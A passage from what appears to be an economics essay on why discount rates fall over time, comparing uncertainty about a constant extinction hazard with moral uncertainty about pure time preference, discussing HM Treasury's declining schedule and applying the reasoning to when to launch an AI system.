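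### Falling rates without reversals

A rate that falls because of uncertainty about a constant hazard need not reverse any plan. In the earlier example, the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 percent. If humanity is still alive in 30 years, that evidence raises the probability of the lower hazard from 50 to 81 percent. The average hazard is then 1.0 percent, exactly the rate that today's calculation assigns to year 30, so the original plan already allowed for what the planner has learned.

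Moral uncertainty about ρ works differently, because the passage of time is not evidence for either view. A planner who resets to even odds between the two views each year also returns to an average rate of 2.55 percent. In the example used to compare methods, this planner plans today to launch in 27 years but would actually launch after about 23. The reversal here brings the launch forward, because all the benefits come after the launch.

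Official schedules lower the discount rate over time because of uncertainty rather than impatience. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) lowers the rate for effects more than 30 years away because the future values of its components are unknown. According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury took the shape of that decline from models based on historical American interest rates. They tested it on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that only uncertainty about lasting changes in growth produces a substantial decline, of about 0.75 percentage points over a century. Ordinary fluctuations in growth are too small and short-lived to do so.

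That reasoning applies to money but not to years of life. HM Treasury still lowers its health rate in the same proportion, even though that rate excludes growth. For a decision about AI, a falling rate on welfare would have to come from uncertainty about the extinction hazard. An official who reapplied the same schedule every year, as if nothing had been learned, could also reverse an earlier plan. However, a schedule that stays flat for 30 years and then falls by half a percentage point should have little effect on a delay of a few years.
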